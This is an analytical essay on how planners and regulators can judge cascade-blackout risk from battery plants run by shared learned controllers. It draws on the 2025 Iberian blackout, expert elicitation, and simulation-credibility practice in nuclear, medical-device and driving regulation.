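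Much of the favourable evidence comes from the method's inventor, and its main measure of performance is the same product of accuracy and information that sets the experts' weights. Some specialists reject the approach, including Bolger and Rowe in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015). The choice of accuracy score may also matter. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) compares five scores on 6,864 expert estimates and finds that they behave differently.

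For a blackout study, a planner could reasonably publish both the equal-weight and performance-weighted results, and rely on the equal-weight one if they differ a lot. Narrower ranges are useful for many decisions, but here the more serious mistake is a range that leaves out the true value. Either way, the planner should ask experts for ranges. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' best guesses gave errors 1.46 times as large as those from the median of an equally weighted mixture, and 1.65 times as large as those from the median of a performance-weighted one. Most of that improvement comes from asking for ranges and combining them properly, and performance weighting adds only about 13%.

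### The missing high-voltage branch

None of this scoring can correct an event tree that lacks a branch. Bell and colleagues chose their four starting conditions by reviewing major disturbances around the world. They considered high voltage as a starting condition but left it out because, to their knowledge, it had not been part of the sequence of events in any of those disturbances. Five years later, a cascade of overvoltage disconnections blacked out Spain and Portugal.

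Bell and colleagues wrote that high voltage could cause a major disturbance by disconnecting generators, and that these disconnections would then produce low frequency, low voltage or an overload. That is close to what happened in Spain. They published no forecast for the Spanish grid, so the blackout doesn't refute any of their estimates.

Treating high voltage as another route to low frequency would give the wrong answer. In the tree, low frequency is dangerous only if operators fail to correct it and the automatic disconnection of customers also fails. Experts would estimate the probability of each failure from ordinary low-frequency events. But in Spain, manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, and overvoltage was widespread before the automatic disconnection of customers began, according to the investigation findings that Albustami and Taha summarise.

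Invented numbers show the size of the error. Suppose each of the four branches contributes 0.002 shutdowns a year, for a total of 0.008, or one every 125 years. Suppose also that a fast overvoltage occurs once every 20 years, operators never have time to correct it, and half of these events end in a shutdown. A separate branch for it contributes

$$0.05 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 0.025$$

shutdowns a year, and the total becomes one every 30 years. If the planner instead adds these events to the low-frequency branch, its $f_k$ rises from 2 to 2.05 and the total hardly changes.

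The oscillation branch would also have been misleading. It would have counted the oscillations before the blackout as corrected, although the operators' corrections also raised the voltage. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that trees of this kind capture feedback poorly. Here, for example, a correction in one branch created the starting condition for another.

An expert panel in 2020 would have had much less reason to include a high-voltage branch than one meeting soon afterward. Power Magazine's *Understanding the April 2025 Iberian Peninsula Blackout* describes a 2021 event in which Spain lost its connections to France. Voltage on the 400 kV grid fell as low as 337 kV and then rebounded to as much as 450 kV, and about 1 GW of generation disconnected because of overvoltage. Such overvoltage disconnections became more frequent through 2023.

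More warnings came in 2025. pv magazine's *An uncomfortable truth* (2026) reports that abnormal voltage swings on 31 January pushed a Spanish nuclear plant to its under-excitation limit, which restricts how much reactive power a generator can absorb. More swings followed on 22 and 24 April. *The prologue of the Iberian Peninsula blackout on 28th April 2025* (Rouco Rodríguez, Echavarren Cerezo and Lobato Miguélez) also describes voltage instability in the week before the blackout.

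A panel that met again in 2022 would have had good reason to add the branch. Bell and colleagues suggested repeating their exercise later to update the results. A repeat should also reconsider which branches the tree includes, starting with near misses that don't fit any of them. International reviewers and workshop participants all examined the original tree, but people who draw on the same history are likely to miss the same things.

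### What experts can know about a learned controller

Bell and colleagues' participants were already uneasy about conventional software. They noted that grids depend heavily on vendors' control software, much of it "black box" and little understood, and that upgrades could change how it behaves. It is even harder to judge how a learned controller would behave in an extreme state, because nobody has seen one operate under those conditions.

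The vendor's engineers have relevant knowledge, such as what the training rewarded and what range of conditions the training simulator covered. From this they might put a 90% probability on the battery plants behaving like controller A, which absorbs reactive power at high voltage, and 10% on controller B, which supplies it. To check such figures, analysts would need a collection of similar controllers whose behaviour outside their training conditions is known, and no such collection exists for grid controllers.

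Calibrating experts on past grid events is a poor substitute for calibrating them on the behaviour of learned controllers. Hanea and Nane rank calibration questions by how closely they resemble the real ones. The best questions are about future events in the same subject, with answers that become known soon after the workshop. Questions about past events in a neighbouring subject are a "last resort", and questions about past blackouts and relay failures belong in that group. An engineer with thirty years in a control room might judge such events very well and still know nothing about how a neural network responds to 1.15 times nominal voltage.

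Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that skill at one kind of task carries over to another. In two studies they cite, experts who were better at judging single quantities tended to be worse at judging the dependence between quantities. The main danger for the forty plants is that they fail together, so the experts who are given the most weight on ordinary questions may be the wrong people to ask about common-mode failure.

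The method's usual question format can also misrepresent an expert's view when plants share a policy. Suppose an expert sees a 10% chance that all forty plants drop out at 1.15 and a 90% chance that none do. If analysts ask how many plants will drop out, the expert's 5% and 50% values are both zero and the 95% value is forty. The classical model requires three different values, so analysts would have to change them slightly. The model then spreads 45% of the probability evenly between zero and forty, which implies a 22% chance of losing more than twenty-five plants, compared with the expert's 10%. Analysts should therefore ask directly for the probability of losing more than twenty-five.

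### What to ask and what to test

| Question about the forty plants | Best source |
|---|---|
| How often will a disturbance push the voltage towards 1.15? | Records of precursors, which experts adjust for planned changes to the grid |
| Can operators stop the rise in time? | Experienced control-room staff |
| Will conventional protection disconnect a plant? | Inspected settings, with experts judging how often equipment fails |
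| What does the controller do at 1.15? | A test of the real device |
| How do forty controllers affect one another? | Simulation with copies checked against the device |
| What has the study left out? | Experts from several fields, with recent near misses in front of them |

Experts can still help estimate how often precursors occur, because they only need to adjust a recorded rate, for example when a power station that used to absorb reactive power is due to close. This requires an existing record, and Bell and colleagues stress that access to it depends on whether the grid operator or regulator cooperates.

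Questions about operators should include a time limit. An experienced operator can judge whether colleagues would switch on a reactor within ten minutes, and can rule out anyone doing it in 38 seconds. The grid code is an unreliable guide to protection settings. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the blackout investigation, reports that many protection settings in Spain diverged from the requirements or did not suit the system's needs. An expert who assumed that plants followed the rules would have given a confident but wrong answer, and inspecting the settings takes less effort than arguing about them.

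A device test is especially valuable because the controller's response is likely to be the most uncertain term. Suppose experts expect between 0.05 and 0.2 relevant disturbances a year, a 50% to 90% chance that operators can't stop them, and a 1% to 90% chance that the controllers then disconnect the plants. Multiplying these ranges gives between one mass disconnection in 4,000 years and one in 6 years. If a test shows that the controller does disconnect at 1.15, the range narrows to between one in 40 years and one in 6.

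Tests can also provide the missing calibration questions. Before a hardware-in-the-loop session, analysts could ask the panel to predict the controller's response in 15 states outside its training range, the minimum number of calibration questions that Hanea and Nane recommend for a typical workshop. The laboratory would supply the answers within days. Because the questions concern the same controller the panel is assessing, the results would show whether anyone on the panel can anticipate its behavior. If nobody can, planners shouldn't use the panel's probabilities for states that the laboratory can't reproduce.

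## How do other fields accept simulations of states they cannot test?

Nuclear weapons designers, reactor engineers, medical device makers and driverless car developers also rely on simulations of states that they can't or won't produce. Each group has had to agree with a government on what evidence can replace the missing tests.

### Nuclear weapons since 1992

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, but the directors of its three weapons laboratories still have to report every year on whether the weapons are safe and reliable, and whether testing needs to resume. They can test most parts of a warhead in the ordinary way, but not the nuclear explosive package. *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), by GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, explains that engineers can't evaluate this package component by component because its operation is highly integrated and nonlinear, and parts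 of it work only at the temperatures and pressures of a nuclear explosion. Cascades are hard to test for a similar reason, because they also depend on how the parts act together.

In place of new explosions, the laboratories use data from about 1,000 old ones, experiments that produce no nuclear yield, simulations and the judgement of weapons designers. Since 2001 they have organised this evidence with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). They identify the critical steps in the weapon's operation and ask how far each is from failing. If a step needs a value of at least $T$ and the design provides $V$, they calculate

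$$\frac{M}{U} = \frac{V - T}{U_1 + U_2}$$

where $M$ is the margin, $U_1$ is the uncertainty in $V$ and $U_2$ the uncertainty in $T$. The National Academies, which reviewed the method at the request of Congress, give the example of a detonator that needs 100 volts, with an uncertainty of 5 volts. The firing system supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. The margin is 50 volts, the total uncertainty is 15, and the ratio is 3.3.

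Planners could calculate the same ratio for the forty battery plants. On the first invented grid, controller A, which absorbs reactive power at high voltage, brings the voltage down to about 1.09 times nominal. Suppose the plants' protection disconnects them at 1.20, and the uncertainties are 0.02 in the voltage and 0.01 in the protection setting. The ratio is then $0.11/0.03$, or 3.7, which is better than the detonator's. But if the plants have controller B, which supplies reactive power, the voltage rises to 1.25. Covering that possibility would require an uncertainty of 0.16 in the voltage alone, which would reduce the ratio to $0.11/0.17$, or 0.65. The ratio therefore depends mostly on whether the planners thought to include controller B.

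The review's main technical chapter, the National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, calls the method "sound and valuable" but finds serious problems with the uncertainties. The laboratories mostly estimated them by varying the inputs of their codes, which misses physics that the codes omit or represent crudely. Where designers did not understand the physics in detail, they set four adjustable "knobs" to match old tests. The reviewers call these knobs the largest gap in scientific understanding of the explosion. In the National Academies' account of Sandia, one of the three laboratories, a senior manager described quantifying uncertainty as a goal and not yet a reality.

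The laboratories also had no agreed definition of $U$. Some values might represent one standard deviation and others two, which matters when the margin is small. Suppose the detonator's margin were 15 volts, for a ratio of 1, and the errors were independent and normally distributed. The detonator would fail about 9% of the time if the stated uncertainties are one standard deviation, but about 0.4% of the time if they are two.

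Another criticism applies directly to plants that share a controller. The reviewers compare two stockpiles, each with a 90% chance that any given weapon works. In the first, manufacturing varies and one weapon in ten is faulty. In the second, the weapons are practically identical, and there is a 10% chance that designers have misunderstood the materials and no weapon works. Using two weapons raises the chance of at least one success to 99% in the first stockpile but leaves it at 90% in the second. A single reliability figure doesn't show this difference, so the reviewers recommend reporting separately how often devices fail and how certain that rate is.

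The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) concluded that the United States can maintain its weapons without explosive tests, provided that it keeps paying for the people and facilities involved. The United States has not checked this judgement about the programme with an explosive test. In October 2026, the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* reported that President Trump had threatened to resume testing in response to alleged Chinese and Russian tests.

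### Reactor accidents

Nobody will break a main coolant pipe on a full-size operating reactor to test its emergency cooling. After such a break, water boils away while radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, and the emergency pumps have to cool the fuel before its metal cladding fails. US rules limit cladding temperature to about 1,204°C, among other criteria, and operators must show by calculation that an accident would meet them.

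Engineers check the computer codes for these calculations against two kinds of experiment. Separate-effect tests isolate one process, such as water rising around hot fuel rods. Integral tests reproduce the whole cooling system at a smaller scale, usually with electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel. An integral test is useful only with a scaling argument, which is a justification for why the small system should behave like the large one.

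OECD/NEA (2016) covers several scaling methods, including one that keeps the ratio of power to volume constant. If power $P$ heats a volume $V$ of water with density $\rho$ and specific heat $c$, and the water is not yet boiling, its temperature rises at a rate of

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{P}{\rho c V}$$

Japan's Large Scale Test Facility has the full height of a reactor's cooling system but 1/48 of its volume. With 1/48 of the power, the water heats at the same rate as in the reactor, so events happen at the same speed. But a pipe of the same length with 1/48 of the volume is about seven times narrower, so it has about seven times as much wall area per litre of water. Heat stored in the metal therefore has a larger effect than in the reactor. Every facility distorts something, so engineers compare facilities of different sizes to check whether a simulation code's errors grow with scale.

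For the final calculation, operators have had a choice since 1988. They can use a deliberately conservative model that follows a list of prescribed assumptions, such as decay heat 20% above an older standard's values. Or they can use a best-estimate model, which aims to be realistic, and state its uncertainty. Guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, then requires a "high probability" that the accident would stay within the limits. A common way to show this is to run the code 59 times with randomly drawn inputs. Since

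$$1 - 0.95^{59} \approx 0.95$$

there is a 95% chance that the highest of the 59 temperatures lies above at least 95% of all the temperatures the code could produce. If even that one is below the limit, the operator has a good case.

The result again describes the code, and it covers only the inputs that somebody varied. These limits are easier to accept for a reactor, because decades of experiments have tested the main processes and a draft standard of the Atomic Energy Society of Japan describes best-estimate codes as a reliable way to extrapolate from those experiments to a real plant. Even a model listed in the NRC's guidance is acceptable only "in a generic sense", and the operator has to justify its use for the particular plant.

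The conservative option is harder to transfer to a grid. More decay heat always makes the fuel hotter, so engineers know to overestimate it. No assumption about the forty plants is as reliably cautious. Assuming that they all disconnect would miss the danger from controller B, which stays connected and pushes the voltage up. Assuming a weaker response from controller A would be cautious on the first invented grid, where the plants help, but would understate the risk on the second, where they overcorrect.

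Scaling is more promising, at least for some questions. In the simple model of the battery plants, the voltage depends on the delay and on $s$, the fall in voltage when all the plants absorb as much reactive power as they can, but not on the number of plants. On the first grid $s$ is 0.10, so each of the forty plants contributes 0.0025. Two plants that could each move the voltage by 0.05 on an isolated section would produce the same $s$ and, if the model is right, the same sequence of voltages. Engineers would need a section on which a plant has twenty times as much effect on the voltage as it does on the regional grid.

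This test would leave out differences in voltage and protection among forty sites, just as a small reactor facility distorts the effect of its walls. Nobody has a comparably reliable rule for cascades across a whole network. The rule Carreras and colleagues used for their blackout model worked on a 2,504-bus network but failed on one with 19,402 buses.

### Medical devices

Manufacturers can't test a new implant in every kind of body, and testing some of the conditions they worry about would injure the patient. They increasingly submit simulations as part of their evidence, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must decide how far to trust those simulations. The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) recommends basing the evidence required for a model on the risk of relying on it. This approach draws on V&V 40,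 a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers.

The manufacturer first states the question that the simulation should help answer and the model's exact role in answering it. The risk of relying on the model depends on its influence, meaning how much the decision depends on the simulation compared with other evidence, and on the harm a wrong decision could cause. If both are low, a rough comparison with a few bench tests may be enough, but if both are high, the manufacturer needs a closer match, more test samples, and test conditions more like those in the patient.

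In 2019, Tina Morrison and colleagues analysed a simulation of how much a blood pump damages red blood cells. They considered two uses of the pump, first during bypass surgery and then to support a failing heart. The pump and the equations were the same, but supporting a failing heart was riskier for the patient and therefore required stronger evidence.

The FDA's guidance also distinguishes a model's agreement with the data used to tune it from its agreement with independent data. A reviewer applying this distinction would have counted most of the match with the western blackout of 1996 as agreement with tuning data.

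V&V 40 has no universal pass mark. The manufacturer proposes how much evidence is enough and the regulator can disagree, which makes the method flexible but leaves a good deal to judgement. A simulation of forty learned controllers in an overvoltage would have high influence, because planners have little else to go on, and a wrong answer could black out a region. The method would therefore require the strongest evidence in the case where planners have the least. That is sensible, but the model would probably fail unless the planner made the decision depend less on it.

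The FDA's guidance was written for physics-based models. MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions* notes that the guidance does not apply to standalone machine-learning models. The FDA's approach would therefore work well for models of the grid's lines and transformers, but not for a trained policy on its own.

### Automated driving

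Driving systems are the closest comparison, because they rely heavily on neural networks. Developers can't stage every dangerous situation on a public road, and even on a test track they have to protect staff and avoid wrecking cars.

The EU regulation on fully automated vehicles (on EUR-Lex) lets manufacturers use simulation as part of their case for approval. It lists five properties for judging the simulation: what it can do, how accurately it reproduces known data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the particular driving system and conditions. Manufacturers must also document their assumptions, the origin of their data and the changes in each release of the simulation software. The assessment ends by defining an "envelope" within which the simulation can support approval. This envelope resembles a validation domain but is part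 of an official assessment.

Approval can't rest on simulation alone. The authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of tests on a track and on the road. It chooses the combinations of parameters, such as speed and type of obstacle, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to prepare the system for a known test. In one test, the car ahead swerves and reveals a stationary obstacle. The manufacturer must also satisfy the authority that the vehicle is safely controlled in untested conditions within its operating range. The rule rightly puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, but it doesn't specify what evidence would be convincing.

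The EU has been cautious about allowing large numbers of driverless vehicles. Under its special scheme for them, a manufacturer could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of one type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted this limit for automated valet parking, where the car moves at no more than 30 km/h, and left the criteria for simulations unchanged.

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes it as the first international regulation for such systems. Virtual testing tools must meet "strict credibility criteria", according to UN News (2026). But a co-chair of the drafting group explained in a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) that the rules depend less on tests than on the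 manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe) and monitoring after the vehicles are in service.

Authorities can still run tests to check the manufacturer's claims. A proposed explanation of these tests, also on GlobalAutoRegs, would allow virtual tests within the simulation's capability. It would also let the assessor choose situations inside, at the edge of or outside the system's intended operating conditions. Testing outside those conditions is especially relevant to grids. A battery controller's vendor may regard 1.15 times nominal voltage as outside its intended range, but the plant will still respond in some way when the voltage reaches that level.

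The motoring federation FIA welcomed the UN rules on automated driving in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but cautioned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology. The rules have been in place for less than six months, so there is little experience of how authorities will judge a simulation in practice.

Monitoring is also a much better safeguard for cars than for grids. Suppose a fault in a driving system occurs once every million kilometres, and the fleet drives ten million kilometres a month. The manufacturer should see about ten cases in the first month, usually in one car at a time. If a voltage of 1.15 occurs once every twenty years, the grid operator will wait twenty years on average for the first case, and it may then affect all forty plants at once.

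### Building up from components to the whole system

All four fields break the problem into smaller pieces that they can test. William Oberkampf and Christopher Roy describe the general method in their 2010 textbook *Verification and Validation in Scientific Computing*. Engineers start with simple problems that isolate one physical process, move on to components and subsystems, and finish with the complete system. Experiments at the simpler levels, such as a hardware-in-the-loop test of one battery controller, are cheap, and engineers can measure them accurately. Closer to the complete system, there are few experiments, with poorer measurements, and sometimes there are none.

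The method works well if a component meets the same conditions in its own test as it does in the complete system. In a cascade, the components create each other's conditions, and a danger can appear only when enough of them are connected. The second invented grid shows this. There $s$ is 0.20, so each plant contributes 0.005. Controller A's response has a slope of 6, so with $n$ plants each voltage swing is

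$$6 \times 0.005\,n = 0.03\,n$$

times the size of the one before, as long as no plant reaches its maximum.

| Plants responding | Size of each swing compared with the last |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 30% |
| 20 | 60% |
| 33 | 99% |
| 34 | 102% |
| 40 | 120% |

Tests with one, ten and twenty plants would all end with a steady voltage. The voltage swings start to grow only with the addition of the thirty-fourth plant, which is identical to the others and would pass any test on its own.

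A subsystem test can still give a warning if engineers measure how strongly the plants interact, not just whether the voltage settled. Swings of 30% with ten plants and 60% with twenty would suggest about 120% with forty. This extrapolation works because the example has a single known mechanism whose effect is proportional to the number of plants. It would fail if the larger swings triggered a protection device that had not activated in the smaller tests.

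The National Academies similarly require QMU to account for connections between the ways a weapon can fail, because a step that only just succeeds can weaken the next one. They consider a valid margin for each failure mode insufficient on its own. The laboratories have an advantage here because the old explosions tested complete weapons, with all the interactions included.

### What a regional grid lacks

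| System | Full-scale data | Stability of the design | Scaled or partial tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | About 1,000 explosions, all before the moratorium | High, apart from ageing and refurbishment | Experiments with no nuclear yield |
| Reactors | A few real accidents | High | Many, with worked-out scaling arguments |
| Medical devices | Patient data for some earlier devices | Usually high for a given model | Bench and animal tests |
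| Driving systems | Growing daily | Low, because software changes | Track tests and simulation with real hardware |
| Grid with retrained controllers | A few blackouts, with older controls | Low | Device tests and a few staged grid tests |

Each of the other fields has at least one strong source of evidence that is unavailable for the grid. Weapons designers have data from past test explosions, reactor engineers have experiments they know how to scale, and medical device makers can often study patients who received a similar product. Developers of driving systems also work with software that keeps changing, as it does on the grid, but they can quickly collect new full-scale data.

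Planners could fill some of these gaps. A grid operator could require vendors to leave a controller unchanged for several years, so that test results stay valid longer, and engineers could design isolated tests around a scaling argument. But there is no archive of cascades involving learned controllers, and nobody should deliberately cause cascades to create one.

Evidence about one version of a controller is also difficult to carry over to the next. Weapons designers face a milder form of this problem when they change a warhead. The National Academies' *QMU and the RRW Program*, a review of a proposed replacement warhead, concludes that any new design would have to be "close" to ones that had been tested. The reviewers strongly prefer a design that lies between two successful ones to a design beyond them. They also found that the laboratories had no accepted way to measure closeness, and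 that adding plutonium to improve one margin could reduce another.

Two neural-network controllers can have very similar weights, or match throughout the operating record as controllers A and B do, and still respond differently to an unusual input. A better measure of closeness would compare the old and new versions' responses across millions of extreme inputs, which a planner with runnable copies of both could do in software. If the responses were nearly the same everywhere, most of the evidence from device tests of the old version would probably apply to the new one. If they differed at 1.15, the laboratory would have to test the new version there.

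## How should a regulator weigh a cascade prediction that history cannot check?

Suppose a company asks to run its learned controller on all forty battery plants, and submits a simulation in which the region survives 1.15 times nominal voltage. The regulator may have a copy of the controller and a laboratory test of one device, but it has no recording of forty such plants at that voltage. It still has to approve the request, refuse it or attach conditions. How much weight it should give the simulation depends partly on whether anyone can validate such a model, which has long been disputed.

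### The dispute over validation

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argue that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system, in the sense of showing that it is true or represents the real processes. Proof is possible only in a closed system, where nothing outside the premises can affect the result. A groundwater model is open, because its builders measure the rock in a few places and have to assume the rest. Even if its output matches the measurements, that doesn't prove the model is right, because other assumptions might have matched too, or two errors might have cancelled out. They cite a review of five such models, none of which had predicted the future accurately when researchers later checked the predictions against events.

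Oreskes and colleagues accept that observations, especially varied ones, can confirm a model to some degree. But they think models are most useful for exploring "what if" questions, showing where more data are needed, and challenging what people already believe.

The argument that models of open systems can't be validated seems too broad to help a regulator decide which models to rely on, since it applies equally to the models engineers use to approve bridges. Oreskes and colleagues fairly answer that confirmation comes in degrees, so people should call a model's performance good, fair or poor instead of declaring the model valid. A grid is also less open than an aquifer, because engineers built it and can inspect its parts. But it is still open in ways that matter for a cascade, since protection settings can be wrong, operators make decisions and controllers are retrained.

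Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, considers a model adequate for a purpose if people who use it in a given type of situation are very likely to achieve that purpose. Adequacy therefore depends on the users, their method and the circumstances as well as on the model. For example, a very accurate model that takes a week to run is inadequate for an operator who has ten minutes.

When nobody can test a model's adequacy directly, Parker recommends indirect evidence, such as how it was built and how it performs in other conditions. One of Parker's examples is a model for comparing water policies in the Rhine delta up to 2100. Its builders checked simulated lake levels against past years and asked experts whether the simulated effects of changing the dikes were plausible. Parker points out that they never explained why passing these checks was enough. A regulator should check whether a cascade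 study explains this about its own tests.

The philosopher Joel Katzav objected that evaluators of climate models often cannot tell whether a model is adequate for predicting long-term change. He would ask only whether its results are real possibilities, roughly those we have no good reason to rule out. Parker replies that revealing possibilities is itself a purpose, and an easier one to meet, so evaluators can fall back on it. This is a good reply, and a regulator can act on it by finding out which claims the simulation is good enough to support.

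A different problem arises when one group builds a model and another uses it. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues from a case in microbiome research that this separation can make adequacy for purpose a poor test. Wallis discusses models of data, but grid models also pass between organisations. A vendor may build a controller model for a connection study, and a planner may later use it in a cascade study the vendor did not anticipate. The regulator could at least require the vendor to state the model's purpose and the range of conditions it covers.

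### Four claims a simulation can support

Bialek and colleagues recommend that modellers who compare a cascade simulation with real data choose quantities that correspond to the conclusions they want to draw. The evidence a regulator should ask for therefore depends on the claim.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A failure path exists | The plants could push the voltage from 1.15 to 1.25 | One simulated path, with each step checked against the real equipment |
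| One measure is better than another | A gentler controller would be safer | The same ranking in every plausible model |
| A cascade reaches a given size | The region would lose 3,000 MW | Accurate thresholds and interactions along the whole path |
| A cascade has a given probability | It would happen once in 100 years | All of the above, plus how often disturbances occur and how failures depend on one another |

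A single simulation run can support the claim that a cascade is possible. If a laboratory test shows that the controller supplies reactive power at a voltage of 1.15 per unit, and the network model shows that this raises the voltage further, the regulator has a credible danger to address. But runs without a cascade can't rule one out, because the model may lack the mechanism that would cause it.

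For the second claim, an inaccurate model can still give the right ranking. Suppose the vendor offers a gentler version of controller A that absorbs half as much reactive power for the same rise in voltage, a slope of 3 instead of 6. On the invented grid with $s = 0.20$, where full absorption by all forty plants lowers the voltage by 0.20, the voltage jumps between 0.95 and 1.21 under the original but settles at 1.094 under the gentler version. On the grid with $s = 0.10$, the original does better, with the voltage settling at 1.094 rather than 1.115.

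With the original controller, the swings grow if $6s$ is greater than 1, so the choice depends on whether $s$ is above about 0.17. A planner who knows only that $s$ is between 0.18 and 0.30 can't predict the voltage precisely but can still recommend the gentler version.

The size of a cascade is harder to predict because a small error can add a group of plants to it. If the simulated voltage peaks at 1.115 per unit and fifteen plants disconnect at 1.12, underestimating the peak by 0.005 means missing the loss of another 1,500 MW. An upper limit on the loss is much easier to defend than a prediction, provided that something other than the model enforces the limit.

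Probability claims are the hardest to check. According to the UK government's *NESO’s North Hyde report*, a response to the investigation of a substation fire, the likelihood of a total power failure in Great Britain "remains low". That may well be right, but nobody can score it without a number. Even with numbers, checking would be slow. Suppose one expert puts the chance at 1% a year and another at 5%. Twenty years without a blackout would multiply the odds in favour of the first expert by only

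$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.95}\right)^{20} \approx 2.3$$

### Who should carry the burden of proof?

Nobody can settle the probability soon, so it matters who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The signatories of the Wingspread Statement, a 1998 declaration on the precautionary principle, wanted the proponent of an activity, rather than the public, to bear the burden of proof. Oreskes and colleagues similarly argue that when a model affects public safety, the modeller should have to show how well it corresponds to the world and where that correspondence ends. Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, reports a related view in *AI Reg Lab* (2026). Participants in a workshop it ran emphasised that the benefits of AI become real only once its users have demonstrably met expectations of safety and security.

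In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because doing nothing has risks too. The forty plants will run some controller, and if the present one handles high voltage badly, as the fixed settings of renewable plants in Spain did, refusing the new one preserves that danger. A defender of precaution can reply that the two risks differ in kind, since a shared policy can fail everywhere at once. The applicant also doesn't have to prove that a cascade is impossible, because evidence that the worst outcome is survivable could be enough.

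The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky took the opposite view in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that people make technology safer by trying it on a small scale and correcting what goes wrong, and that demanding proof in advance prevents this learning. A regulator who took this approach might approve five of the battery plants, watch them for two years, and then approve more.

This approach can miss the risk of a cascade. If the voltage reaches 1.15 once every twenty years on average, a two-year trial has only about a 10% chance of including such an event. A trial can also be too small to show the danger, as on the invented grid where the swings grow only with the thirty-fourth plant. An incrementalist can reply that engineers should measure the interaction at each stage, and that no stage should be large enough for its failure to bring down the region's grid. The two views largely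 agree on this limit to the size of each stage.

### A limit of 25 plants per policy

Grid planners already limit how much generation one failure can disconnect. Britain's planning standard, for example, caps the sudden loss from a single fault at 1,800 MW. By the same logic, a group of forty 100 MW plants run by one policy counts as a single 4,000 MW power station. Large groups of separate sites sometimes respond together. Cuthrell (2026), in *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability*, describes events in which more than 1,000 MW of computing load dropped off the North American grid within seconds.

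The region in the example survives a loss of 2,500 MW, so the regulator could allow each policy to run at most 25 plants. If all the plants with one policy trip at once, the region loses at most

$$25 \times 100\ \text{MW} = 2{,}500\ \text{MW}$$

This holds whatever the cascade model predicts about the controllers.

The limit relies on the figure of 2,500 MW, which planners also calculate with a model, although they can check that model against real losses of large power stations. The region might withstand only a smaller loss on an evening when voltage is high and some equipment is already out of service. Splitting the plants into two groups of 20, which leaves a margin of 500 MW, would therefore be better than splitting them into groups of 25 and 15.

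#### What the limit leaves uncovered

A battery plant that switches from full discharge to full charge changes the balance of supply and demand by 200 MW, twice as much as one that trips. If 25 plants did this together, the change would be 5,000 MW. To guard against this, the regulator would have to limit each policy to 12 plants, so the forty plants would need at least four policies.

The plants can also do harm through voltage. The next table uses the grid with $s = 0.10$ and a disturbance that would hold the voltage at 1.15 if the plants did nothing. Controller B supplies reactive power at high voltage.

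| Plants with A | Plants with B | Voltage settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 1.094 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.150 |
| 15 | 25 | 1.175 |
| 0 | 40 | 1.250 |

With 25 plants on controller B, the limit keeps the voltage well below 1.25, but the result is still worse than if no plant had responded. With an even split, the helpful plants cancel out the harmful ones.

Knock-on failures are another gap. Suppose all forty plants have a well-behaved response like A's but run two different policies, and the 25 plants running one of them trip. The region can replace the 2,500 MW, but those plants were also absorbing reactive power, and without them the voltage rises from 1.094 to about 1.122, even ignoring the effects of the lost power on the rest of the network. Any other plant with protection set to 1.12 then disconnects too, taking the total loss above 2,500 MW. The Spanish cascade spread in much the same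 way.

Finally, two policies may not be as different as they look. Suppose each has a 10% chance of tripping its plants at 1.15. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two failures, the chance of losing both groups is

$$0.1^2 + \rho \times 0.1 \times 0.9$$

If two control policies each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1% if their failures are independent, 5.5% if the correlation $\rho$ between them is 0.5, and 10% if they always fail together. Two vendors that trained their policies in the same simulator could easily have made the same mistake. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program, written by different people from one specification, and found that the versions failed on the same inputs more often than independence would predict. The regulator should therefore ask about shared training data, simulators and code before it treats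 two policies' failures as independent.

#### What the limit costs

Splitting the fleet between two independent policies raises the chance of losing at least one group at 1.15 from 10% to 19%, but lowers the chance of losing all forty plants from 10% to 1%. The split is worthwhile if the region can survive the smaller losses. It also requires testing two controllers instead of one and checking that they don't work against each other.

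The limit may also have a running cost. Suppose the second-best policy earns $200,000 a year less at each of twenty plants, or $4 million in total, and a regional blackout costs $2 billion. The limit then pays for itself if it prevents at least one blackout every 500 years. If the voltage reaches 1.15 once in twenty years, and losing all forty plants always causes a blackout, two independent policies prevent one about every 220 years. With a correlation of 0.5, they prevent one about every 440 years, which barely justifies the cost. These figures are invented, but with a break-even calculation the regulator only has to judge whether the real risk is above or below the break-even point.

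### What regulators have said about AI in control since 2025

The most directly relevant guidance, Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), states that AI systems "cannot be fully tested, nor completely explained". Ofgem expects much of the overall reliability to come from the system around an AI component, and suggests engineered protection, human intervention and monitoring. It also mentions diversity in AI components as one way to detect drift in a system's behaviour. A limit on how many plants can share a policy would instead use diversity to contain a failure that nobody detected in time.

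Ofgem's guidance describes good practice and supplements existing obligations. Ofgem prefers to regulate outcomes because detailed rules would have to cover every eventuality in a fast-changing technology. This keeps the guidance flexible but leaves companies to decide how much testing is proportionate, and a regulator would want to know whether that testing was adequate before a cascade happened.

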